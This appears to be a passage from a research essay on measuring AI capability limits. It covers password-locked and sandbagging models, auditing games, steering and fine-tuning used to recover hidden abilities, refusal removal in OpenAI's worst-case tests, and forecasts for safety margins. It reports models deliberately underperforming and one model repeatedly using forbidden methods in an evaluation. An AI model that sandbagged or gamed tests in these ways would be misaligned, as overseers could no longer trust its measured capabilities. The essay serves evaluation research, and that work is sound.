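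Fort's small models produced plausible outlines of an attack on FreeBSD, but none included Mythos's method of splitting the attack across 15 separate requests. Nobody tested whether the outlines would work. Fort had also given the models information about which defences were missing and how little room there was for the attack code, so the outlines relied on analysis the models hadn't done themselves.

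## Experiments that try to reach a model's limit

A small model may fail to find a flaw because it lacks the ability or because nobody has elicited it, and its score is the same either way. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding an ability in a model and then testing which methods recover it. Developers have also tried to get the best performance they could from ordinary models, without knowing the models' limits in advance.

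### Abilities hidden behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built their test in four steps:

1. Collect good answers to a set of problems, and poor answers from a much weaker model.
2. Train a capable model to give good answers when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate the weak model when it doesn't.
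3. Try to recover the good answers without using the password.
4. Compare the result with the model's score when it has the password.

In the programming task, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights learned to imitate Pythia-1B, which has one billion. The other tasks were competition mathematics, explaining bugs in code, multiple-choice questions and a toy problem about combining functions.

All the recovery methods in this study allow fine-tuning. On tasks that needed long answers, training on a single good example often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because the model can learn much less from a single letter than from a full solution. On bug explanations, scores rose quickly but stayed well below the level with the password.

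Poor examples limited how much of the hidden ability was recovered, however many there were. Solutions written by Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised the locked model above Llama's own level but often left it far below its hidden ability. This limit matters for the strongest models because the only available examples may come from an older model. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 with demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

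If nobody can write good answers but someone can recognise them, reinforcement learning can reward the model when it produces one. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and bug explanations. It worked less well on mathematics, because Pythia-1B is so bad at it that the locked model rarely produced a right answer to reward. A model locked to produce random text never improved. Repeated sampling also depends on the model sometimes producing a right answer.

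### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to protect their locks against clever prompts, so their models are a poor test of prompting. *The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), compared prompting, fine-tuning and "steering", which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that *The Elicitation Game* found prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden abilities but steering could not. When the hidden ability was writing code, only fine-tuning worked.

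Prompting did much worse against people who set out to defeat it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run by UK AISI with two outside partners. One team prepared five models, and a second team had to work out which of them were *sandbagging*, or performing below their real ability. Cedar imitated a weaker model on many tests, while Oak hid its ability only on a set of hacking puzzles. The other three models hid nothing. The first team also gave some of the models odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the second team.

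In the first phase, the auditors could not train the models, and after 160 person-hours they had classified only one of the five correctly. They tried worked examples and 16 other system prompts, including Bible verses. Cedar gained less from prompting than two models with no hidden abilities.

In the second phase, the auditors could fine-tune. Training on one correct solution, written by a stronger model, brought out everything Cedar had been hiding, and a check after the game showed it would have worked on Oak too. But training Oak on other tasks didn't bring out its ability on the hacking puzzles, so an evaluator who doesn't know which task to train on could still miss it. Greenblatt and colleagues, however, had found that training on examples from one subject often unlocked others, even when the subjects had different passwords.

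The second phase also showed that a locked model can score higher than it does with the password. The password raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by 13 points, but the single example raised it by about 35. One of the honest models gained 10 points on doctoral-level science questions in the same way, so even a model with no lock can have a sizeable elicitation gap.

Some of these gains are probably overstated, because the auditors kept whichever version scored best on the test itself. The gains at tic-tac-toe are even weaker evidence of skill, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in the example.

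### Changing the model's internal activity

A November 2026 paper, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, still calls fine-tuning on correct examples the most widely adopted approach. Le and colleagues show that steering can match fine-tuning on password-locked models without changing the weights. Their method needs access to the model's internals, so it would work on an open model but not through an ordinary online service.

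At each layer, a model represents what it has read as a long list of numbers, $h$. Le and colleagues find the direction $v$ in which $h$ differs most clearly, on average, between honest and sandbagged answers. Then they set the model's position along that direction to $t^\star$, the average position for honest answers:

$$h \mapsto h - (h^\top v)\,v + t^\star v$$

In tests on 11 locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, this method recovered 94% to 101% of the difference between the locked and unlocked scores.

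Their measurements also suggest why earlier attempts at steering failed. In one small Qwen model, the locked state was at −28 and the unlocked state at +68. Performance stayed low until the position reached roughly +31, about 61% of the way, and then rose sharply. Setting the position to zero recovered only 26% of the hidden performance because zero is below that threshold.

The method still requires examples of the model behaving honestly. Le and colleagues got these from the locked models by supplying the password, but anyone who has the password can unlock the model without the method. Without the password, an evaluator would need another source of honest answers. Le and colleagues suggest that a few honest examples could be enough, and they needed only two to five pairs of honest and sandbagged runs to find the direction.

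It also failed against "circuit-breaking", a form of training that disrupts the model's internal processing whenever a protected topic comes up. Fixed edits did not restore coherent answers, because later layers disrupted the processing again. On three models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, recovery was 99%, 94% and 44%.

### Why a hidden ability differs from an undiscovered one

There are several reasons to expect a planted ability to be easier to recover than a natural one:

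- The lock may be a simple switch, as the threshold in the Qwen model suggests. A natural ability may depend on several skills that the model has never used together.
- Greenblatt and colleagues usually trained the model to do the task well before hiding the ability, so good answers may have stayed unusually close to the surface. In their toy problem, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples as models locked later.
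- The researchers know that the ability exists and what score to expect. Someone testing an ordinary model doesn't know when to stop looking.

Natural gaps can also be easier to close, because nobody designed them to resist discovery and some come from a cut-off prompt or a missing tool. By contrast, the team that built Cedar trained it to leave no visible signs of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues add that a model that reasons about its own sandbagging might be easier to catch than theirs, or harder if it adapts to the tests.

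Password tests also leave out much of what a scaffold can add. They measure whether a method recovers an ability that the right prompt could have brought out, not what the model could do with better tools, in a larger agent system or after extensive new training.

### OpenAI's worst-case training

OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train such a model from scratch. They fine-tuned the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and then to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

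In biology, the retrained model improved substantially on many tests. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and training the model to browse the web. On one test, the released version had scored zero only because it refused to answer.

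Cybersecurity training helped much less. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the exercises on simulated networks. OpenAI also tried fine-tuning on successful solutions and having the model choose the best of several next steps, but neither raised scores by more than 4 points. Wallace and colleagues extrapolated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set at least once.

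OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what people could already do in biology but would not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same training, so their worst-case scores are probably too low. This bias makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, which supports OpenAI's conclusion about the added risk but does not help show how capable gpt-oss could become.

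A stronger effort might well have got further. Wallace and colleagues say their training data was small and incomplete and their scaffolds were basic. They suggest that specialised software, combinations of models or further pre-training could help. Many of the failures in cybersecurity were also general problems, such as wasting time, mishandling tools and giving up too soon, and Fulcrum's changes to its scaffold made a later model give up less often.

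Fort's experiments support this view, because the released version of gpt-oss-120b found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs with nano-analyzer. This result is consistent with OpenAI's scores, because OpenAI tested on puzzles and simulated networks, and its training data contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. It shows that a serious and expensive effort can leave a closely related skill unmeasured.

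### A scaffold that more than doubled the result

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6, published with the model in February 2026, gives an example of unexpected room for improvement with fixed weights. In one test of AI research skills, the model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that performs a heavily used calculation. The best result was a 190-fold speed-up with Anthropic's standard scaffold and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental one, about 2.2 times as much.

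Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 8 hours to achieve a 200-fold speed-up and about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold one. By that measure, the new scaffold raised Opus 4.6's result from the equivalent of slightly less than 8 hours of expert work to more than 40. Anthropic inferred that the model had "some capability overhang constrained by current tooling rather than fundamental model limitations".

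The gain was also about as large as that from a newer model. A third-party summary of test results, *Claude Opus 4.6*, lists a 399-fold speed-up for Claude Mythos Preview, slightly less than Opus 4.6 achieved with the experimental scaffold. An evaluator who had seen only the standard result for Opus 4.6 could have concluded that a 400-fold speed-up required the next generation of models.

This is a single task, and the only one in its group for which Anthropic reports a score with the experimental scaffold. The two figures are the best results from each set-up, so more attempts or a larger inference budget could explain part of the difference. Anthropic doesn't describe the scaffold or give its budget when it reports the result. It says that Opus 4.6 repeatedly used forbidden methods in two parts of a kernel evaluation, but not whether the model did so in the 427-fold run.

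The result is consistent with the large gains from scaffolds on other tasks with frequent feedback, since an agent can measure a kernel's speed after each change.

### How hard developers say they tried

For the research tasks in the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic studied failures and revised its prompts, experimented with context length, and gave the model ways to reflect on its work and store notes outside the context. Anthropic ran each test 30 times and usually reported the best result. It also tested several versions of the model from different points in training, including some without safety training, and used the scores from all of them in its final assessment.

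That is more than most published benchmarks do, but on the kernel task the standard scaffold still produced less than half the speed-up of the experimental one. Using many elicitation methods is therefore weak evidence that a score is close to the model's limit.

Anthropic also asked 16 of its technical staff whether three months of better scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought it unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given positive answers, some of which conflicted with other things they had said. It reports that all five either had been judging an easier or different question or became more pessimistic on reflection, and its summary gives the result as 0 out of 16. But Anthropic describes follow-up only with these five, which could lower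 the count but not raise it.

OpenAI's *GPT 5 6 August Updates* says that OpenAI tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". Using maximum effort is sensible, but effort is only one of the settings that affect the score. A better scaffold, a larger budget or more attempts could still raise it, so the result is a lower bound on what the model can do.

A useful record of effort also has to list the active safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model, where Fable has additional safeguards that block some biology and cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors. A low score for Fable on such tasks might reflect the safeguards more than the model's ability, much like gpt-oss's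 score of zero when it refused to answer.

### What a failed attempt can establish

As in comparisons of scaffolds, the best score so far is a lower bound on the model's limit, provided it reflects real success at the task. A new method that fails to beat that score does not change the bound.

Repeated attempts can put a rough upper limit on a model's success rate with one set-up. Suppose 30 independent attempts at a task all fail. If the true success rate were 9.5%, the chance of at least one success would be about 95%, because $1 - 0.905^{30} \approx 0.95$. A rate above 9.5% is therefore unlikely with that scaffold, prompt and budget. The 30 failures are only weak evidence about how the model would do with any other scaffold.

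To learn something about untried methods, one has to ask how likely the search was to find a better method if one existed. Call that probability $q$, and let $\pi$ be the probability, before the search, that a much better method exists. After the search fails, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{\pi(1-q)}{1-\pi q}$$

Suppose, for example, that $\pi$ is 50%. A failed search lowers the probability only to 44% if the search was weak ($q = 20\%$), but to 9% if it was strong ($q = 90\%$). A failed search can therefore give almost no reassurance or quite a lot, depending on the quality of the search.

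Tests with planted abilities come closest to measuring $q$. For a model like Cedar, $q$ was low for a search that used only prompts and high for fine-tuning on one good example from the right task. Those values don't apply to an ability that needs new tools or a different scaffold. OpenAI's study is fairly good evidence that more training of the same kind on similar data would have added little in cybersecurity. It is much weaker evidence about better scaffolds, which it explored only briefly.

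Future searches may also be better than the one on record. In another of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 had to build a scaffold to improve the performance of Claude Haiku 3, a much weaker model, on a text-based task. Opus 4.6 scored 0.975, above the 0.9 that Anthropic equates with about 8 hours of human work. As models get better at building scaffolds, outsiders will be able to search more widely and cheaply than the developer did before release. A safety margin based on the developer's own search may then become too small, even if the model's weights don't change.

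## Forecasts, safety margins and the dispute over hidden capability

A developer who has searched for better methods and found none still has to decide whether to release the model. A bound on later improvement helps with that decision only if it specifies five things:

- *Tasks.* A limit on bug fixing is little guide to biology or hacking.
- *Inference budget.* With unlimited attempts, a model that succeeds once in a million tries will eventually succeed.
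- *Permitted methods.* The bound has to specify whether people may fine-tune the model, build new tools or get help from experts and other models.
- *Period of discovery.* People may find better methods next month or in five years.
- *Confidence.* Without a probability, nobody can check whether a series of bounds was any good.

A complete bound might read: "There is a 90% chance that nobody will get this model above 40% on these 200 hacking tasks within a year, at up to $10,000 per attempt and with its weights unchanged." If a developer published 50 such bounds, about five should fail.

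A bound can also be a price, the least an agent must spend to reach a chosen score. In its July 2026 review of capability metrics, METR notes that spending should ideally include other costs, such as running experiments. A claim that an attack would cost at least $1 million per success is easier to use than a claim that the model can't carry one out, because one can compare the price with what an attacker could afford.

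### Forecasts with weak and strong elicitation

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made separate predictions for agents with little elicitation and agents with a lot. They worked in two steps, from a model's release date $x$ to its rating $z$ on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, and from that rating to a benchmark score $y$:

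$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \sigma(ez + f)$$

The low-elicitation forecast used results from 17 models run in one simple scaffold, with at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens per task. The high-elicitation forecast added the best results from public leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved around 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. The top scaffolds often had more tools, more inference and prompts written for the benchmark, so the 29-point difference combines the effects of all three.

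| SWE-bench Verified | Forecast for January 2026 | Expected to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Low elicitation | 54% | January 2028 |
| High elicitation | 87% | March 2026 |

The low-elicitation forecast proved too low almost immediately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, the same month as the paper, and scored 62.3% before anyone gave it a custom scaffold. In 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 93.1% with the minimal mini-SWE-agent, more than a year ahead of the January 2028 date.

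The high-elicitation forecast was more accurate. Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, roughly 6 points below the prediction for January 2026. When Pimpale and colleagues tested their method on older data, the typical error was 9.5 points, so a 6-point miss is not unusual. That test used question-answering benchmarks and windows as short as two months, so it provided little evidence about longer forecasts for agents.

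The forecast was most wrong about the gap between the two lines. Better elicitation multiplied Claude 3.5 Sonnet's odds of success by about 3.3, and the forecasts for January 2026 implied a factor of 5.7. For Opus 5.5, the best alternative to mini-SWE-agent multiplied the odds by only about 1.4. Developers had by then trained their models to reason at length and work as agents, which probably built in much of what the elaborate scaffolds of 2024 had supplied. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it ignored reasoning training. Leaked solutions may also have raised the later scores.

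On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the two forecasts for January 2026 were only 11 points apart, at 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues think the gap was small because people had put far less effort into eliciting performance there. Anyone who uses a measured gap as a safety margin will face the same problem, since the gap tends to be smallest where people have tried least to elicit performance. For RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, no strongly elicited scores existed, so they made only one forecast. Its 95% interval for reaching expert level ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

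All these forecasts are for the best model available at a given date. They can't show how much one released model will improve, because new models and new methods both raise the trend.

### Predicting expensive results from cheap runs

Evaluators could choose a safety margin more confidently if short tests predicted the results of long ones. AISI lists this as an open question and is working on methods. It also wants to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more compute still lets a model solve harder tasks.

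Repeated independent attempts are the easiest case. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, predicted coverage at up to 1,000 attempts per problem from an average of 1 to 100. Their method assumes that the success probabilities $p$ of different problems follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. It estimates the curve from the observed successes and then averages over it:

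$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^k\big]$$

It also gives more attempts to the problems that the model has solved least often, because easy problems hardly affect coverage at large $k$. On mathematics, programming and attempts to get around models' safety training, these forecasts came closest to the true values. The usual method, which fits a straight line on logarithmic axes, often predicted success rates above 100%.

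The method requires attempts to be independent, each with a fixed chance of success, so it doesn't apply to an agent that learns from test results or reflects on its mistakes. Kazdan and colleagues could also check their predictions against only 10,000 attempts per problem, and they point out that leading developers need to predict several orders of magnitude further.

Such a forecast depends heavily on the assumed curve. Suppose a model attempts each of 1,000 tasks 16 times. If its chance of success per attempt is 0.1% on every task, it will solve about 16 tasks at least once. If its chance is 1% on 100 tasks and zero on the other 900, it will solve about 15. These results are nearly the same, but with 1,000 attempts per task the model would solve about 632 tasks in the first case and 100 in the second.

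A larger set of tasks would eventually separate those two cases. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that it doesn't always help. For any fixed number of attempts per task, some pairs of difficulty patterns produce exactly the same results on any number of tasks, yet lead to different coverage with more attempts. If all one knows is that a share $u$ of tasks remains unsolved after $n$ attempts, then the share unsolved after $k$ attempts can lie anywhere in the range

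$$u^{k/n} \;\le\; \text{share unsolved} \;\le\; u$$

With 40% unsolved after 16 attempts, the share unsolved after 1,000 could be anything from practically zero to 40%.

Counting how often the model solves each task narrows the range. Singh and Singh tested this on data that *Large Language Monkeys* released, which has 10,000 attempts per problem. With 16 attempts per task, the share of tasks still unsolved after 1,000 attempts was uncertain by a factor of between 1.5 and more than 2,600 across four combinations of model and benchmark. With 64 attempts, the uncertainty fell to about 3% for the two models tested on competition mathematics. These ranges leave out the sampling error of a small benchmark, so a forecast from a real test would be less certain. Even so, a few dozen more attempts per task can make a forecast much more precise.

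On a set of primary-school word problems, the beta method underestimated the unsolved share by a factor of at least 85. The model solved one problem only 13 times in 10,000 attempts and every other problem more than 20% of the time, which a smooth curve fits badly. I estimate from those rates that about 0.2% of the set would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, so the forecast of overall coverage was still nearly perfect, though the error would matter to someone who cared about that one problem.

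Long runs by a single agent are harder to predict. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) explains why a benchmark's average can rise smoothly with the logarithm of the token budget. On any one task, success climbs steeply within a narrow range of budgets, but that range differs between tasks, so the average rises gradually. Short runs may therefore give no sign of which tasks longer runs would solve.

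Jorgensen and colleagues' full test used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with at most 50 million tokens per run, or about 27 billion in all. A much smaller test, with 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens, was enough to tell successive generations of models apart. But ranking two models is easier than predicting how much either could do with 50 million tokens. The researchers found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, and they conclude that evaluators will have to keep running longer tests.

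A straight line can also overestimate what a larger budget will add. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and measured progress in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. The agents kept improving throughout, but their gains per tenfold increase in budget peaked and then declined, so a line extended from the steepest part would have predicted too much. By the largest budgets, all four were gaining less than 400 points per tenfold increase on the combined benchmarks, which is less than independent sampling would gain. Independent sampling gains exactly 400 because the best sample is ten times as likely to be in a batch ten times as large, and odds of 10 to 1 correspond to 400 Elo points.

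Toby Ord describes a similar pattern in a comment on *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026). Judging by eye, he thinks some models' time horizons at first grow as roughly the fifth power of compute, so doubling compute multiplies the horizon by about 32. At higher levels of compute, further increases lengthen the horizon much less.

A formula can also set the performance ceiling in advance. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits a scaling law to AI research agents working in groups of one to eight for up to 72 hours. Its formula requires performance to approach 100% as time or the number of agents grows without limit. The formula may predict results for an untested group size well, but it can't be used to tell whether performance would level off at, say, 70%.

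### How developers and regulators set margins

A safety buffer of the kind Davidson and colleagues propose is a deliberate gap between what a model can do in tests and the level at which it would be dangerous. One way to express it is in training compute. If $C$ is the compute used for the model, $G$ the compute-equivalent gain that people might find after release, and $C_{\text{danger}}$ the compute at which an unenhanced model would be dangerous, the developer should release the model only if

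$$C \times G < C_{\text{danger}}$$

$G$ is hard to choose. The settings that Lifland and colleagues considered defensible give values of $G$ from 4 to 40 for one year of new enhancements. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a developer would have to stop between 10 months and 2.3 years short of the dangerous level. For a model with public weights, $G$ would also have to cover every later year in which people still use the model.

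Outside evaluators often depend on the developer for information about better methods. METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied partly on the company's assurances about elicitation. A developer may already have a far better scaffold, as Anthropic did when it tested Opus 4.6 on kernels. An honest assurance makes this unlikely, but it can't cover methods that nobody has tried.

Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model. They also agree to include a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. But the code doesn't specify the size of the margin or a standard inference budget, so two developers could follow it and reach very different conclusions about similar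 models.

Regular re-testing is another way to deal with later discoveries. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a new comprehensive assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Re-testing replaces one long forecast with several short ones. It works for a model that the developer can still restrict or withdraw, but if the model's weights are already public, a worrying result would come too late.

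In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi proposes adding explicit budgets to the EU code. Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for one call to the model and test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. This would close the loophole of testing a model at low effort and selling it at high effort. But a limit per call doesn't limit the whole task, and Caparelli Piochi notes that an agent may make hundreds of calls. Developers of open-weight models could only publish this information in the model's documentation, since they don't control the computers that run the models.

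The table compares four of these approaches with the requirements for a bound.

| | Tasks | Budget | Methods | Later discoveries | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues, high elicitation | Two agent benchmarks | Varies | Best public scaffolds | Included, but mixed with new models | Ranges of dates |
| Kazdan and colleagues | Maths, programming, evading safety training | Number of attempts | Independent attempts | Left out | Depends on the assumed curve |
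| McFadyen and colleagues | Seven benchmarks | Up to 100 million tokens | Plain ReAct scaffold | Left out | Covers tested budgets only |
| EU code of practice | Serious risks | Not fixed | State-of-the-art elicitation | Margin required, no size given | Not fixed |

None of them gives a probability that a particular model will stay below a particular score as methods improve.

### Noam Brown on ceilings that nobody has time to find

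Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argues that measuring a leading model's limit is no longer practical. In the June 2026 No Priors interview *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, he says that GPT-5.5 and similar models can keep improving for weeks on some benchmarks with a reasonable scaffold. The only sure way to learn what a model can do in six months of work is to run it for six months, but OpenAI releases a new model every two or three months, so each model has a successor before anyone has found its limit.

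According to Brown, how much extra computation helps depends on the task. If a model no longer stores Abraham Lincoln's birth date, a week of computation won't recover it. At the other extreme, a program that tries random numbers will eventually solve any sudoku. Research falls between these extremes. Brown found that models could make the poker algorithms from his doctoral work about 1,000 times faster, but could not invent a better algorithm even when he gave them a lot of time.

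Brown's concern about safety comes from a gap in spending. In his Stanford lecture slides, *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) puts the cost of typical safety evaluations at under $100 and notes that a determined state could easily spend $10 million on inference, more than 100,000 times as much. He told the No Priors podcast that most developers' safety frameworks don't specify a budget, though some are better than others.

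MIRI offers the best evidence on the other side. It finds that performance levels off past some number of tokens in every release period it examined, and that models trained with more compute score higher at any inference budget. It estimates that matching a tenfold increase in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference. If that rate held as inference spending rose from $100 to $10 million, the extra spending would match a roughly 3,700-fold increase in training compute. The plateaus are a strong reason to think it would not hold that far.

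MIRI also finds that the largest useful token budget grows over time, which supports part of Brown's argument. AISI's budget curves suggest that MIRI and Brown are each right about different tasks, because the curves flattened early on medical conversations but not on command-line work. AISI cautions that the plateaus in its cyber tests could move with larger samples.

Brown's favourite example of hidden ability is the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026. Other people then got the disproof from GPT-5.5, which was already public, by asking it to list possible approaches, picking a promising one and telling it to continue. Brown thinks a general scaffold could have explored every approach on the list without this help for between $1,000 and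 $100,000.

The example shows that GPT-5.5 could produce the necessary steps. It is weaker evidence that anyone would have found them, because the people in the example already knew that the conjecture was false and could recognise the right path. Fort's small models had a similar advantage because they received the one function that contained the FreeBSD bug. Brown's general scaffold would need no such hint, but he made a rough guess at its cost and did not measure it in an actual run.

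Brown's essay, also from June 2026, argues that anyone willing to pay could probably have reproduced Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google system that spends much more computation on each question. If so, a safety test of the ordinary Gemini 3 should have covered what Deep Think can do, because outsiders could have built an equivalent without Google's permission. The argument is strongest if Deep Think is only a scaffold around a public model, because outsiders could not have copied any extra training. A reproduction with a published cost would be stronger evidence than the general claim.

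Brown's talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, which has the same title as the essay, recommends plotting performance against compute and updating safety frameworks for realistic high-compute use. His slides add that evaluators should extrapolate the curve to higher compute. Doing so is sensible for a tenfold or perhaps hundredfold increase. Going from $100 to $10 million would be a much longer extrapolation than any over which the forecasts above have held, and agents' gains had already begun to shrink within the range that *When Agents Slow Down* tested.

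Brown also sees expensive tests as a preview, since something that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. That 10,000-fold fall would take four years at the tenfold yearly decline that Gundlach and colleagues use. At either rate, a fixed sum buys more capability every year, so a bound stated in dollars needs a date.

### Whether coding results apply to neglected work

Even when researchers agree on a budget, they disagree about how much ability remains hidden. Those who think there is a large overhang point out that companies replace their models within months and do far more research on the next model than on the last one. They add that users of GPT-3 needed years to find most of what it could do. In their view, the fact that nobody can name a hidden ability today means little, because people could not have named the later discoveries about GPT-3 in advance either.

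Sceptics answer that reinforcement learning has since brought out most of the easily reached ability, at least on the kinds of tasks used in training. They also cite METR's scaffold work, which added less to GPT-4 than OpenAI's own training had. They see little reason to expect a dramatic improvement from scaffolds built three years from now if months of skilled work achieved less than waiting for the developer's next round of training.

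Much of the disagreement is about whether METR's result applies outside programming. METR's tasks resemble the software work that earns developers money and that models are trained on most. Models have had much less training in running a business or clicking through websites. When Anthropic had Claude run a small shop, it judged that many of the model's mistakes came from missing scaffolding, such as better prompts and easier business tools. Extending METR's result to this kind of work assumes that developers' thorough search for improvements in programming is representative of fields where they have searched much less.

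The best reply is that a neglected task may also be harder. Operating a website through screenshots is slow and unnatural for a language model, so a high error rate doesn't prove that better elicitation would lower it. A scaffold with detailed instructions for one task also relies heavily on its designer's intelligence, so it is debatable how much of the result to credit to the model.

Time limits may also hide ability in research tasks. In the blog post *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr argues that several benchmarks compare short AI runs with much longer human work. On PaperBench, which asks agents to replicate machine-learning papers, human researchers scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. The agents' shorter limit was reasonable in April 2025, when the best agents stopped improving after a few hours, but it would be less reasonable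 for agents that can make progress for days.

Sceptics have suggested a practical way to bound hidden capability. An evaluator measures how well a model does on the tasks that developers train for most heavily, then assumes that better elicitation could raise its performance on messy, neglected tasks to the same level. If the model can handle four-hour programming jobs, for instance, a cautious evaluator would assume it could also handle four-hour jobs in running a business.

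This gives a usable number today and is more cautious than accepting a poor score at face value. But it assumes that performance on heavily trained tasks is already near the limit. The kernel result for Opus 4.6 casts doubt on that, since kernel optimisation is a form of programming and a new scaffold still more than doubled the speed-up. The assumption could also fail for tasks that depend mainly on knowledge, because a model's knowledge of biology may far exceed what its programming skill would suggest. If future models hold back during tests, the gap could grow even in familiar fields.

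The results on unfamiliar games and on Fulcrum's poem task support the overhang view where an agent gets frequent feedback. But the small differences between scaffolds in *ShellBench* are evidence against the claim that similar gains are available on every neglected task.

Sceptics ask whether the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's if people used every method now known. The MirrorCode results suggest they could not, at least at rebuilding programs. On kernels, however, a better scaffold brought Opus 4.6 level with the later Mythos Preview. Repeating this comparison every six months, on the same weights and a wide range of tasks, would show how much capability people discover after release. Developers could then use that record to set their safety margins.
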